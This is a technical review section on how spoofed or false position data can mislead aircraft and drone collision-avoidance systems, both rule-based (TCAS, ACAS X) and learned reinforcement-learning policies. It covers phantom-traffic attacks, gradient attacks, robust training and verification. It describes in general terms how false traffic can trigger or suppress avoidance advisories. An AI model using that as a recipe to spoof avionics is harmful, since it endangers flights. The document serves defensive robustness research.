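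## Are learned policies easier to mislead than rule-based systems?

An aircraft with false data can respond sensibly to a situation that doesn't exist. Any system can do that, whether or not it is learned. Its decision function can also respond badly to the false situation itself, because a small change in the input has moved the output a long way. To separate the two, let u* be the speed change that an ideal rule would command, and u the one that a learned policy commands. With true data s and false data s̃,

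u(s̃) − u*(s) = [u*(s̃) − u*(s)] + [u(s̃) − u*(s̃)]

The bracket containing only u* is the error caused by the false data, which no rule can avoid without other information. The last bracket is the policy's own error.

In the earlier crossing example, the right response to the true miss distance of 57 m was to speed up by two steps. Given the false miss distance of 141 m, an ideal rule would keep the aircraft's speed unchanged. If a learned policy given the same false distance slowed the aircraft by one step, it would be three steps from the right response. The false data would account for two of those steps and the policy for one.

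Only the last bracket can make a learned policy do worse than an ideal rule. Most of the attack experiments didn't give the same false data to a rule-based aircraft, so they can't show how large that bracket is. The best available evidence comes from the systems built for airliners and larger drones, and from attempts to prove how neural-network versions of those systems behave.

### Rules, tables and networks

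TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and issues an alert if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both below set thresholds. To choose a direction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that it then advises the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives the required separation.

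These rules are as exposed to false data as any neural network. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, 20 seconds from their closest approach, with the intruder 200 feet above the ownship. After the pilot's response delay, a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute covers about 375 feet, so descending gives 575 feet of separation. If false data places the intruder 200 feet below the ownship, TCAS advises a climb. The climb appears to give 575 feet of separation but actually leaves 175, less than the 200 feet there would have been if the pilot had done nothing.

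Hand-written rules can also be hard to predict. Katz and colleagues say that even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis, because their effects on collision risk and alert rates are hard to foresee.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that gives a numerical penalty for each possible advisory in each situation. The system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty and repeats the lookup every second. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, not alerting the pilot had a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off had a penalty of 0.1, so ACAS X advised levelling off.

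Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time from a collision:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Q is the cost of advisory a in state s, and c is its immediate cost. P is the probability of each possible next state s′, and "min" selects the advisory with the lowest cost in s′. Suppose a collision costs 1 and issuing an advisory costs 0.01. If climbing leaves a 20% chance of collision a second later and doing nothing leaves a 60% chance, then Q is 0.21 for climbing and 0.60 for doing nothing. When calculating costs for one second earlier, the algorithm uses 0.21 as the cost of reaching this state.

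Engineers specify the model that supplies the probabilities, which includes random accelerations by the intruder and delays in the pilot's response. ACAS X is not a learned policy, because a computer produces its table by optimisation rather than training.

ACAS X also allows for uncertainty about where the aircraft are now. Its tracker supplies a set of possible states, each with a weight, and the system averages each action's penalty over them, using those weights. Suppose the tracker gives a weight of 70% to a safe pass and 30% to a collision, and that a climb has a penalty of 0.1 in either case. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0 in a safe pass and 1 in a collision, which averages to 0.3, so ACAS X advises a climb. TCAS works from a single estimate and might not alert, because the most likely state is harmless.

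Averaging helps with noise only if the weights reflect the real uncertainty. If steady, plausible false data lead the tracker to put 99% of the weight on a safe pass, the expected penalty for doing nothing is only 0.01, and the system issues no alert.

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The standardised system uses optimised lookup tables, according to the algorithm description listed by GlobalSpec. Researchers often use the same name for a set of neural networks, which are a research prototype. *Reluplex*, by Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), explains that the table for turns took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. (The survey cited above is by Sydney Katz and others.) Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's values in less than 3 MB.

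| System | How it chooses a manoeuvre | Is it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Hand-written rules, applied to one estimate of the traffic | No |
| ACAS X, including the standardised ACAS Xu | Cost table from dynamic programming, averaged over possible states | No |
| Prototype ACAS Xu networks | Neural networks that approximate a cost table | Yes, by imitating the table |
| Zongo and colleagues' policy | Neural network that outputs a probability for each speed command | Yes, by reinforcement learning |

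Airline rules provide only for systems that aren't learned. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either version 7.1 of TCAS or ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant that replaces it. The regulation exempts unmanned aircraft.

### False traffic in a system that isn't learned

The study of ACAS X by Smith and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a system that uses no learning can be misled. The researchers took 6,000 recorded flight paths from around major airports, added one false aircraft to each, and ran the ACAS X code on the combined data. Each false aircraft stayed within limits they had derived from the technical standards.

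For each flight, a search program tried different paths for the false aircraft and kept the most disruptive one. The 44% success rate reported earlier is therefore the share of flights for which the search found a working attack. A single attempt would presumably succeed less often.

In 54% of the flights, the false aircraft produced at least a traffic alert, which tells pilots to look out for another aircraft. In 44%, it produced a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre or what to avoid. In 37%, the advisory called for a climb or descent. Descending aircraft received advisories in 68% of flights, compared with 30% for climbing aircraft and 20% for those in level flight. The rate ranged from 19% at one airport to 63% at another. The airport with the lowest rate also had the fewest flights that started or ended within the more vulnerable altitudes, which helps explain the difference.

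The longest continuous advisory in a flight typically lasted 25 seconds, not far from the 33-second average that Smith and colleagues cite for real advisories. Climbing aircraft deviated furthest, by a median of about 900 feet, compared with about 580 feet for the others. Outside an avoidance manoeuvre, a deviation of more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude counts as a reportable error.

The attacker couldn't place the false aircraft wherever they liked, because ACAS X estimates an intruder's distance and direction from the radio signal instead of reading them from a message. The attacker could also start a manoeuvre but not control what followed. In real traffic, other aircraft would respond with their own avoidance systems, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

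The simulation didn't include those other aircraft, and the target always followed its advisory at once, which real pilots might not do. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which crews who suspected a fault tended to turn off the manoeuvre advice or the whole system. That stops the false manoeuvres but also removes the protection, and a drone that flies itself has no crew to make the choice.

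The limit on placing the false aircraft came from ACAS X's sensors and had nothing to do with its cost table. Katz and colleagues note that ACAS X may not use a position from ADS-B for collision avoidance until it has checked it by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. A neural network behind the same sensors would have the same protection. A cost table that relied on Remote ID, as Zongo and colleagues' drones do, would lose it. Comparing a certified system with a learned policy can therefore easily turn into a comparison of their sensors. (Checks of this kind have their own section below, as do laboratory attacks on real TCAS equipment.)

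### What a phantom does to a cost table

The ACAS X table covers one intruder at a time, so when there are several, the system has to combine their costs. Katz and colleagues describe a cautious method that judges each manoeuvre by its worst result across all intruders. In their example, two intruders are equally far away on opposite sides, and the system advises no turn because turning either way could be equally bad.

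If one of those two aircraft were a phantom, it would cancel a turn that the real one requires. Suppose the real intruder is on the left and the phantom on the right, with these invented costs:

| Manoeuvre | Cost from real intruder | Cost from phantom | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Turning right is clearly the best action until the phantom aircraft is added, which makes the system keep flying straight even though that carries half the maximum possible cost. The error comes from how the system combines the costs for different intruders, so it can occur even when the table for single intruders is optimal.

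The ACAS Xu cost tables work less well in crowded airspace, even when every aircraft is real. Roux and colleagues simulated aircraft that started around a circle and all headed for its centre, choosing their turns from an ACAS Xu cost table. With two aircraft, there were no near mid-air collisions in 50,000 runs. They also tested adding up the costs of all intruders, which did worse than choosing turns at random when there were more than three aircraft. They say adding up the costs is the official ACAS Xu method, although Katz and colleagues describe the worst-case method for ACAS X in general.

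That layout forces every aircraft into the same place, so it is far harsher than normal traffic. But it shows that a phantom could push a table-based system into a type of encounter it handles badly. A learned policy trained with many aircraft might handle an extra one better, though nobody appears to have tested this with phantoms.

### Learned policies against a geometric rule

The most direct comparison between a learned policy and a hand-written rule uses random errors instead of an attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, compares two learned policies that control a drone's speed and heading with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric rule that tries to increase the distance between aircraft at their closest approach. One policy was trained on accurate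 positions and the other on positions with random, bell-curve noise.

The learned policies consistently lost separation less often than MVP, and training with noise made only a minor difference. Both policies tended to change speed and stay on course. This may have helped, because a geometric rule that steers has to select a side to pass on, and position errors can easily reverse that selection, as the earlier calculations showed.

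In an earlier comparison by Rahman and colleagues, MVP tolerated errors better than velocity obstacles, another geometric method, which rules out velocities that lead to a conflict. MVP did better because it explicitly aims for the largest distance at the closest approach. It was therefore not a weak baseline, and the comparison shows that rule-based methods can react quite differently to the same bad data.

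The NLR result is evidence against the idea that learned policies are inherently fragile. But their lower count with noisy data could be partly because they separate aircraft better in general. Isolating their tolerance of noise would require comparing how much each method worsens when the noise is added.

The result is also weak evidence about deliberate falsification, which doesn't average out as noise does. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 30 m. Over 16 decisions, the average error is typically about 30/√16, or 7.5 m, so a drone that keeps correcting its speed can recover from a few bad readings. If a spoofer shifts every reading by 30 m in the same direction, the average error is still 30 m.

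Training with noise doesn't prepare a policy for this, since persistent errors hardly ever occur by chance. With the same noise, a reading is wrong by more than 60 m in a given direction about 2.3% of the time. The chance of five such readings in a row is

0.023⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 160 million. A policy trained for two million steps, as Zongo and colleagues' was, would almost certainly never encounter it. The policy also learns to do well on average over the noise, so it has little reason to prepare for a rare sequence that would be disastrous. Whether deliberate exposure to such sequences works better is a question for the next section.

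### What verifiers have proved about the ACAS Xu networks

A network can react more erratically than a table to small changes in its inputs. ACAS X interpolates between the costs in its table. If an advisory has a cost of 0.2 at one entry and 0.3 at the next, its cost halfway between them is 0.25, and engineers can find the steepest change anywhere by comparing neighbouring entries. The advice can still switch suddenly, but only where two advisories have the same cost and are therefore equally good by the table's measure. A network trained to match the table's entries may produce quite different costs between them.

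A small network that processes data on one intruder is also harder to mislead than one that processes a large traffic table, if both networks' outputs are equally sensitive to each input. In the earlier example, a six-point swing required only a sixth of a point from each of 36 inputs. With five inputs, each would have to contribute 1.2 points.

Formal verification can check the gaps between test points. A verifier proves that a statement holds for every input in a region, or finds an input for which it fails. For sudden changes, the usual statement is local robustness. A network N is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

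N(x) = N(x₀) for every x in which no number differs from x₀ by more than δ

Here N(x) is the advisory that the network rates best.

*Reluplex* was the first method to prove properties of networks as large as the ACAS Xu prototypes. Each prototype network takes five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The network has 300 hidden units that each compute max(0, z), so a unit either outputs zero or passes on its input z unchanged.

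Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex first solves the linear part without the on-or-off conditions, then repairs the units that violate them. It tries both possibilities for a unit only if repeated repairs fail. Guy Katz and colleagues found that trying both for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

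One paper tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same throughout the largest region tested (δ = 0.1). At the other two, the verifier proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a change of advice within δ = 0.05. These results show that robustness varies between inputs. The paper doesn't convert δ into metres or degrees, so we can't tell from them whether a realistic position error would change the advice.

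A network that never changed its advice would be perfectly robust but useless, and near the point where "turn left" should become "turn right", it may be acceptable for the advice to hold only within a tiny δ. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, the same team, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), therefore proposed limiting how far each advisory's score may move, regardless of which advisory the network chooses. With δ fixed at 0.018, they proved that no score moved by 0.03 or more at any of five inputs, but two of the five failed under a stricter limit of 0.01.

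These proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs. A proof of global robustness would cover every pair of nearby inputs in a whole region. For that, Reluplex had to analyse two copies of the network at once, and in 2017 could do so only for networks with a few dozen units.

The method also proved statements about sensible behaviour, for example that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. For one network, the verifier found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

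Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the ACAS Xu networks were among the smaller problems, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network had 138 million, although some of the tests on it involved changing only one pixel of an image. The leading tool calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output and, when those limits are too loose, splits the problem into smaller regions.

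Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying a small avoidance network, but its structure can still make verification difficult. The contest included image networks with attention mechanisms, whose designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because such networks are hard to verify. Zongo and colleagues' policy also uses attention, and because it samples its commands, a useful proof would have to limit how much the probabilities of those commands can change.

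### A proof takes the input as given

A network whose individual decisions are locally robust can still let aircraft collide, even without an attacker, because each piece of advice changes the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters by combining the prototype networks with the aircraft's motion and working backwards from collisions. It found that the networks could fail to keep aircraft apart.

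A robustness proof offers some protection against false data. If the true traffic differs from the reported traffic by no more than δ in any input, the network gives the same advice as it would on the true data. But the proof can't guarantee that the difference is that small, and the slowly growing offset described earlier will eventually exceed any fixed δ.

The proofs about sensible behaviour depend on the input in the same way. If an intruder is directly ahead but false data place it far to one side, the network can advise "clear of conflict" while the aircraft flies towards the intruder. This doesn't break the rule about intruders directly ahead or invalidate the proof, because no intruder is ahead in the network's input. If the network is also robust around that false position, small corrections to the data won't change the advice.

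## Can training make a policy withstand false inputs?

Training can make a policy less sensitive to the kind of false data it trained on, but the benefit may not extend to other kinds of errors. If the input contains no information about an aircraft's true position, training cannot enable the policy to recover it.

Zongo and colleagues have published the most detailed attempt to train a policy to withstand false inputs in drones that share position reports. They falsify the policy's observations during training. A group at Cranfield University in England began by disturbing its policy's commands instead, and later added false observations of increasing strength.

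### Training as a game against the data

Zongo and colleagues set up training as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. The policy chooses speeds, and the adversary chooses the false observation that the policy receives with probability R at each step. The policy tries to maximise

V_rob(S) = expected value of r + γ[(1 − R) · V(S′) + R · min V(Ξ)]

Here S′ is the true next state, Ξ is a false observation within the permitted bounds, and "min" selects the Ξ with the lowest value. Suppose the next reward is zero, the true next state has a value of −2 and the worst false observation has a value of −10. With R at 0.35 and γ at 0.99, the robust value is 0.99 × (0.65 × −2 + 0.35 × −10), or about −4.8. Without an adversary, it would be about −2.0.

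Finding the worst Ξ exactly would take a search at every step. Zongo and colleagues instead use the one-step formula given earlier, S − κ · sign(∇V), where κ contains the bound on each number. It takes one gradient calculation, while the iterated attacks in the Cranfield studies take 10 to 50. Zongo and colleagues prove that the formula's error in the worst-case value is at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L limits how quickly the gradient of V can change. Halving every bound therefore cuts this maximum error to a quarter.

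The bounds here are not small, however. A full table has 12 position coordinates, each with a bound of 60 m, and the squares of these bounds add up to 43,200. To keep the error below one point, which is the extra penalty for one second within 100 m of another drone, L must be below about 0.00005. The value network has no finite L at the borders between its straight-line regions. For observations near a border, the paper uses a weaker limit proportional to the size of κ and to how much the gradient changes within the bounds.

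Zongo and colleagues first trained the nominal policy on accurate data using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They then froze this policy and used it as a teacher for a second one, which trained on false observations with R set to values between 0 and 0.5. The adversary used the teacher's value network throughout so that it would keep attacking the same weaknesses.

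The second phase adds two penalties, called regularisers, to the usual training loss. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

If the policy chooses "speed up" with a probability of 90% on one observation and 88% on another, and the ratio between the other two commands' probabilities stays the same, the divergence is about 0.002. If the second probability is 10% instead of 88%, the divergence is about 1.76.

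The *invariance* regulariser penalises the new policy for choosing differently on the true and false observations of the same traffic. The *anchoring* regulariser penalises it for departing from the teacher on accurate data. Each has a weight of 0.01.

Zongo and colleagues also removed one regulariser at a time. Without anchoring, the policy had many NMACs even when all its data were accurate, which they attribute to a collapse of what the network had learned. A useless policy can indeed satisfy invariance alone, since one that always held its speed would never change its decision because of false data. Without invariance, the policy did well at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply above an R of about 0.5. The version with both regularisers did best.

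### What the robust policy gained

The test used the BlueSky simulator, the 60 m position bounds and 100 episodes at each corruption rate. With accurate data, the two policies were about equally safe.

| Result | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest R with almost no NMACs | About 0.25 | About 0.35 |
| NMACs per episode at R = 0.95 | About 18 | About 5 |

At the highest corruption rate in the table, the robust policy had about 72% fewer NMACs, although five per episode would be unacceptable in real traffic. The gain was smaller at moderate rates. The robust policy was trained on corruption rates up to 0.5, and it began to have NMACs within that range.

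The main limit, as Zongo and colleagues acknowledge, is that each second's corruption is independent of the last. At R = 0.35, a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average. A 16-second approach to a crossing would include about ten accurate observations, so the policy has many chances to correct a mistake. Under a drift attack like the one Panda and Guo simulated, it would have no such chances. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

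The results at R = 0.95 come closest to a persistent attack, because runs of false observations then last 20 seconds on average. The robust policy's large advantage there is encouraging, but the adversary still recalculated its false observation every second and did not keep the error in one direction. A steady offset could therefore have a different effect.

The choice of attack may also have favoured the robust policy. If the tests used gradients from the teacher's value network, as training did, the attack was designed to exploit the nominal policy's weaknesses rather than the robust policy's. A fairer test would calculate a new attack for each policy.

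Zongo and colleagues compared their method only with the nominal policy. They acknowledge that this comparison shows some benefit from training on false data, but not that their formula works better than an iterated attack or random noise. The version without the invariance regulariser is a partial check. If it trained on the same false observations, its good results at low corruption rates suggest that exposure to false data, or even the anchoring alone, accounts for part of the benefit.

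They also note that the training method cannot distinguish one drone's contribution to safe separation from its neighbour's, so it could credit one drone for a conflict that the other resolved.

### The worst-looking traffic may do the least harm

This adversary makes the traffic look as dangerous as possible, which does not always do the most harm. The crossing example, in which the ownship will actually cross first with a miss distance of 57 m, shows why.

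| False positions | Apparent miss distance | Sensible response to the false data | True miss distance after that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 60 m forward | 14 m, ownship crosses first | Speed up at least twice | 106 m or more |
| Ownship 60 m forward, intruder 60 m back | 141 m, ownship crosses first | Hold speed | 57 m |
| Ownship 60 m back, intruder 60 m forward | 28 m, intruder crosses first | Slow down twice | 8 m |

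The first row looks the most dangerous, so an adversary that minimises apparent value would tend to prefer it. Yet it prompts the right manoeuvre. The second row looks safe and leaves the drones on course for an NMAC, while the third makes the conflict worse. (The formula moves every coordinate by its full bound, so it wouldn't produce exactly these rows, but the objective it approximates allows all of them.)

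Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, identified this mismatch in an attack that minimises V. An action chosen for a bad false state may not be bad in the true state. In their experiments, the attack usually worked poorly against policies trained with PPO, the method that Zongo and colleagues use.

The attack evidently did some harm in the drone simulation, since the nominal policy reached 18 NMACs per episode. But a policy that withstands it could still be vulnerable to false data that make a conflict look harmless. A more direct attack would minimise

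Σ π(a | s̃) · Q(s, a)

where π(a | s̃) is the probability of action a given the false observation s̃, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action in the true state s. The attacker then gets no credit for making the traffic look dangerous unless the policy's response does harm.

This calculation can be fast. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes a gradient attack that evaluates actions in the true state and produces an answer within 10 milliseconds. Even at 10 milliseconds per observation, two million training steps would need less than six hours of attack calculations, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer the one-step formula.

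An attacker can also plan ahead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, where the attacker's actions are false observations. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives a similar formulation, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward in the true state.

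A trained attacker of this kind could learn to hide a conflict until too little time remains to resolve it, even if an early false observation did no immediate harm. Testing the robust policy against such an attacker would be more informative than raising R further. The attacker would also need limits on how the false position can move from one second to the next, or it could learn to make jumps that no real aircraft could make.

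### What the long-run bound guarantees

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much reward the policy can lose. Let B be the average divergence between the policy's probabilities on true and false observations, and let Q_max be the largest size that any action's value can have. The average loss from one decision based on false data is then at most Q_max√(2B). Adding up future decisions gives

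long-run loss ≤ [γR / (1 − γ)] · Q_max · √(2B)

With γ at 0.99 and R at 0.35, the factor in square brackets is 34.65. Two values between −Q_max and Q_max can differ by at most 2Q_max, whatever the policy does, so the bound adds information only if

34.65 × √(2B) < 2

which requires B to be below about 0.0017. In this simulation the requirement is stricter still. Every reward is zero or a penalty, so all values lie between −Q_max and 0 and can differ by at most Q_max. B then has to be below about 0.0004.

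These limits are strict. Changing the probability of one command from 90% to 88% already gives a divergence of 0.002. Zongo and colleagues don't report the B that their policy achieved. The invariance regulariser does little to bring B within these limits, because at its weight of 0.01, a divergence of 0.0017 adds only 0.000017 to the training loss.

B is an average, so it could also be low even if false data completely reversed the policy's choice in a few rare states. If false data cut the probability of the right command from 90% to 10% in one state out of 1,000 and changed nothing in the others, B would be about 0.0018. That state could be the approach to a crossing. An attack can also steer drones into states that were rare when Zongo and colleagues measured the average, and the divergence may be larger there.

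Another problem is that the long-run formula's limit on the gap between V and V_rob, as printed, fails for a policy that always holds its speed. False data never change that policy's decision, so B is zero and the formula allows no gap. V_rob is still lower than V, because its definition includes the low value of false observations in which drones appear closer together. The proof supports a claim about the reward lost through badly chosen actions, not about the gap between V and V_rob.

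On a conference poster about the same work, Zongo and colleagues call the one-step limit a "safety guarantee". But it limits lost reward, which depends on long periods at a moderate distance as well as brief NMACs, so even a tight limit would not translate directly into a number of NMACs. The evidence that the policy is safer comes from the simulation.

### Disturbing the commands instead of the data

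False data can cause a collision only by changing what the aircraft does, so a policy that tolerates disturbed commands might also tolerate some false observations. In their 2024 study of spoofing designed to cause conflicts, Panda and Guo at Cranfield trained a policy to tolerate disturbed commands, a method they call action-robust reinforcement learning. This policy produced more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than the other learned methods they tested.

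During training, an adversary network contributes to each command:

a = (1 − α) · a_policy + α · a_adversary

α is the adversary's share. If the policy chooses a heading of 0 degrees and the adversary chooses 90, the drone flies at 9 degrees when α is 0.1. Panda and Guo train the two networks together and add random noise to the updates, which helps keep the training from settling on a poor solution. They look for a mixed equilibrium, in which each side draws from a mix of strategies and neither could do better by changing its own mix.

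This training makes the policy leave room for imperfect manoeuvres, but it doesn't expose the policy to false data. The disturbance is limited to the adversary's share, whereas a false observation can reverse the command. In the crossing example, false data made the policy slow down when it should have sped up. A policy that could recover from accelerating slightly too little might still not recover from braking.

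A larger α prepares the policy for stronger disturbances but interferes more with learning. In a later study, Panda and Guo trained versions with α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the rewards became more variable as α rose. No version was best against every attack. When they measured how far gradient attacks shifted each policy's value estimates, the policy trained at 0.2 did best at one moderate attack strength and the one trained at 0.3 did best at higher strengths.

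### Switching between policies

Panda and Guo responded by keeping all four policies, adding an ordinary one, and switching between them. Their method, discounted Thompson sampling, keeps a running score of each policy's successes and failures. At each step, it draws a plausible success rate for each policy from that policy's score, then uses the policy with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for a policy with little evidence, so the method still tries it occasionally.

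Before adding each new result, the method multiplies the old scores by 0.8. A result from five steps ago then counts for about a third as much as a new one, so the choice can change when the attack changes.

The method's definition of success is a weak point. The method scores a policy by how far the attack moves its value estimates from those of the ordinary policy on accurate data. If the shift is 2 for the best policy and 4 for another, the second gets half the first's success probability. The simulator can calculate this score because it has both the accurate and the false observations. A spoofed drone has only the false ones, so it could not calculate the score in flight. It could use a policy chosen in simulation, but would then need another way to recognise which attack it was facing.

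Panda and Guo call the system *antifragile*, meaning that it improves under stress. They state a theorem that expected reward rises at a rate that stays above zero in the long run. This cannot hold for a reward with an upper limit, because the reward would eventually exceed that limit. Switching between the five policies can improve results while the method finds the best one, but the policies themselves don't learn during the flight.

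In tests with several moving obstacles and 50-step gradient attacks, switching gave about 5% more conflict-free flights than a policy trained on false observations, and about 10% more than one trained with an adversary that sometimes took over the controls. However, the number of conflicts varied less with the policy trained on false observations. The comparison also gave switching an advantage, because Panda and Guo prepared it with attack strengths up to 2.5, while the policy trained on false observations was trained only at 1.0.

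For the spoofing test, Panda and Guo report rewards but no conflict counts. Switching scored highest, and two of the hardened policies scored notably lower. Since the reward includes path length, these scores are better evidence of efficient flight than of safe separation.

### A curriculum of stronger attacks

The Cranfield group next adapted one policy instead of switching between several. In *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) start with the action-robust policy for α = 0.1 and expose it to gradually stronger gradient attacks. The revised version, cited earlier under its new title, drops "antifragile" and adds tests of mission success.

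The method tries to keep the policy's value estimates stable as the attacks get stronger. It uses the temporal-difference error, which compares the value estimated for one step with the reward received plus the value estimated for the next:

TD error = r + γQ(next state) − Q(current state)

At each stage, the method collects these errors for the current value network and for a frozen copy from the previous stage. It sorts both lists and averages the differences between matching entries to get the Wasserstein distance. If the errors are 1, 2 and 4 in one list and 1, 3 and 7 in the other, the distance is (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.3. Training reduces this distance. The attack strength then rises by 0.25, and the newly adapted network becomes the reference for the next stage.

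Raising the strength in steps of 1.0 or 2.0 gave lower rewards under spoofing than smaller steps did. Panda and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the value estimates.

Sorting the errors discards which situation produced each one. Suppose the old network has an error of 0 near another aircraft and 5 in empty sky, and in the new network these errors are swapped. The sorted lists are identical, so the distance between them is zero, although the new network is much worse where accuracy matters most. The revised method has no separate term that trains the network to predict rewards during adaptation, so this loss would not correct the swap.

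The adapted policy nevertheless reached the destination on nearly every flight in the main spoofing test, which used a constant position offset that was not part of its training. It did so at all traffic densities, while the other policies often ran out of time. The ordinary policy, which had no defence, did better than several of the robust ones.

As noted earlier, though, success in this test meant arriving within 500 steps, not keeping a safe distance.

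A separate set of 100 flights provides some evidence about safety. With a constant offset and eight moving obstacles, the adapted policies had fewer conflicts on average than the action-robust policy they started from. Panda and colleagues compared versions whose training stopped at strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The average numbers of conflicts were similar, but the version stopped at 4 was the most consistent, which they cite as support for choosing it. If these flights influenced the choice, the constant offset was not an entirely unseen test for the final method, though this probably mattered little because the averages were similar.

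The other robust methods may have performed poorly partly because of how Panda and colleagues trained them. One of these methods penalises changes of action under false observations, much as Zongo and colleagues' invariance regulariser does. The appendix of the revised paper gives this method's training length as 40 episodes in one place and 100 in another. Panda and Guo trained their action-robust policies for 200 episodes in the switching study. Panda and colleagues caution that their comparisons reflect these particular versions of the methods.

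### How large were the offsets?

Because the Cranfield simulator mostly uses abstract units, the table compares each offset with the route length (12.8 units at Cranfield) and the distance the policy is supposed to keep (1.5 units). For the 8 m limit, one unit again counts as one metre.

| Test | Position offset | Share of route length | Share of protected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching study | 0.04 to 0.06 units | 0.3% to 0.5% | 3% to 4% |
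| Curriculum study, constant offset in the conflict test | 0.05 units | 0.4% | 3% |
| Curriculum study, limit of the growing offset | 8 m | 62% | 530% |
| Zongo and colleagues, bound per coordinate | 60 m | 0.6% | 60% |

The small Cranfield offsets are similar to the 60 m bound as a share of the route. But the protected distance matters more for separation, and as a share of that, the offsets are equivalent to only 3 or 4 m in Zongo and colleagues' simulation. The 8 m limit would be equivalent to more than 500 m, though the offset may not reach it during a short flight.

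The constant offset is small, which fits the earlier suggestion that the networks, not the geometry, caused the mission failures. Under the reward function, the drone reaches its goal when it comes within 0.5 units of it, which is ten times the 0.05 offset. If the mission test used the same threshold, an offset that small should not have prevented arrival. The simulator may instead have added the offset to an already shifted position at every step, which would have produced an offset of 5 units after 100 steps. The description of a constant offset doesn't suggest this, but releasing the code would settle the question.

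The switching study's offset also varies randomly between 0.04 and 0.06 at each step, but always in the same direction, so it has the persistence that Zongo and colleagues' model lacks. However, an offset of 3% of the protective radius would rarely turn a safe pass into a conflict through geometry alone, so good results against it are weak evidence that a policy could withstand a large navigation error.

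### Does robustness carry over to another attack?

Robustness can carry over from one type of attack to another, but it often doesn't. The clearest evidence is a table of average rewards in the first version of the curriculum study. Higher rewards (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Strong gradient attack | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| Trained to act the same on true and false observations | −54.4 | −363.1 |
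| Trained on several attack strengths, to adapt quickly | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Trained with an adversary that sometimes takes over | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| Trained with an adversary blended into each command | −73.2 | −307.1 |
| Curriculum-adapted | −47.8 | −60.1 |

Of the four existing robust methods, the policy trained to act the same on true and false observations performed best under the gradient attack and worst under the constant offset. The offset was far smaller than the changes this policy had trained against, so training against large errors did not guarantee good behaviour with small, steady ones.

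This result raises doubts about Zongo and colleagues' method, which uses a similar invariance penalty. It isn't direct evidence against the method, because their anchoring regulariser was designed to stop the policy from losing its ability to fly well, and their simulation has many drones reacting to one another. Running their policy with a constant 60 m offset would show whether the result applies to it.

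The curriculum-adapted policy, which was trained on gradient attacks, is the main positive case. It kept its performance under a constant offset, and it reached the destination in the fewest steps under the growing offset that made obstacles look farther away. But under the constant offset, its reward was only about 11 points higher than the ordinary policy's, compared with a lead of roughly 190 to 300 points over the other robust policies. Much of its apparent success came from avoiding the damage that the other defences seem to have done.

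Panda and colleagues also offer a mathematical certificate for transfer to new attacks. It bounds the change in reward by comparing the TD errors under the new attack with those from the last stage of training. This comparison requires data from the new attack, so the certificate cannot cover an attack that nobody has simulated.

The proof also assumes that two attacks with similar TD errors must have similar effects on the flight, which isn't true in general. The standard result is the converse, that similar effects produce similar errors if the errors change smoothly. An intruder hidden on the left and one hidden on the right could produce the same list of errors but require opposite manoeuvres. The case for transfer therefore depends on the simulations.

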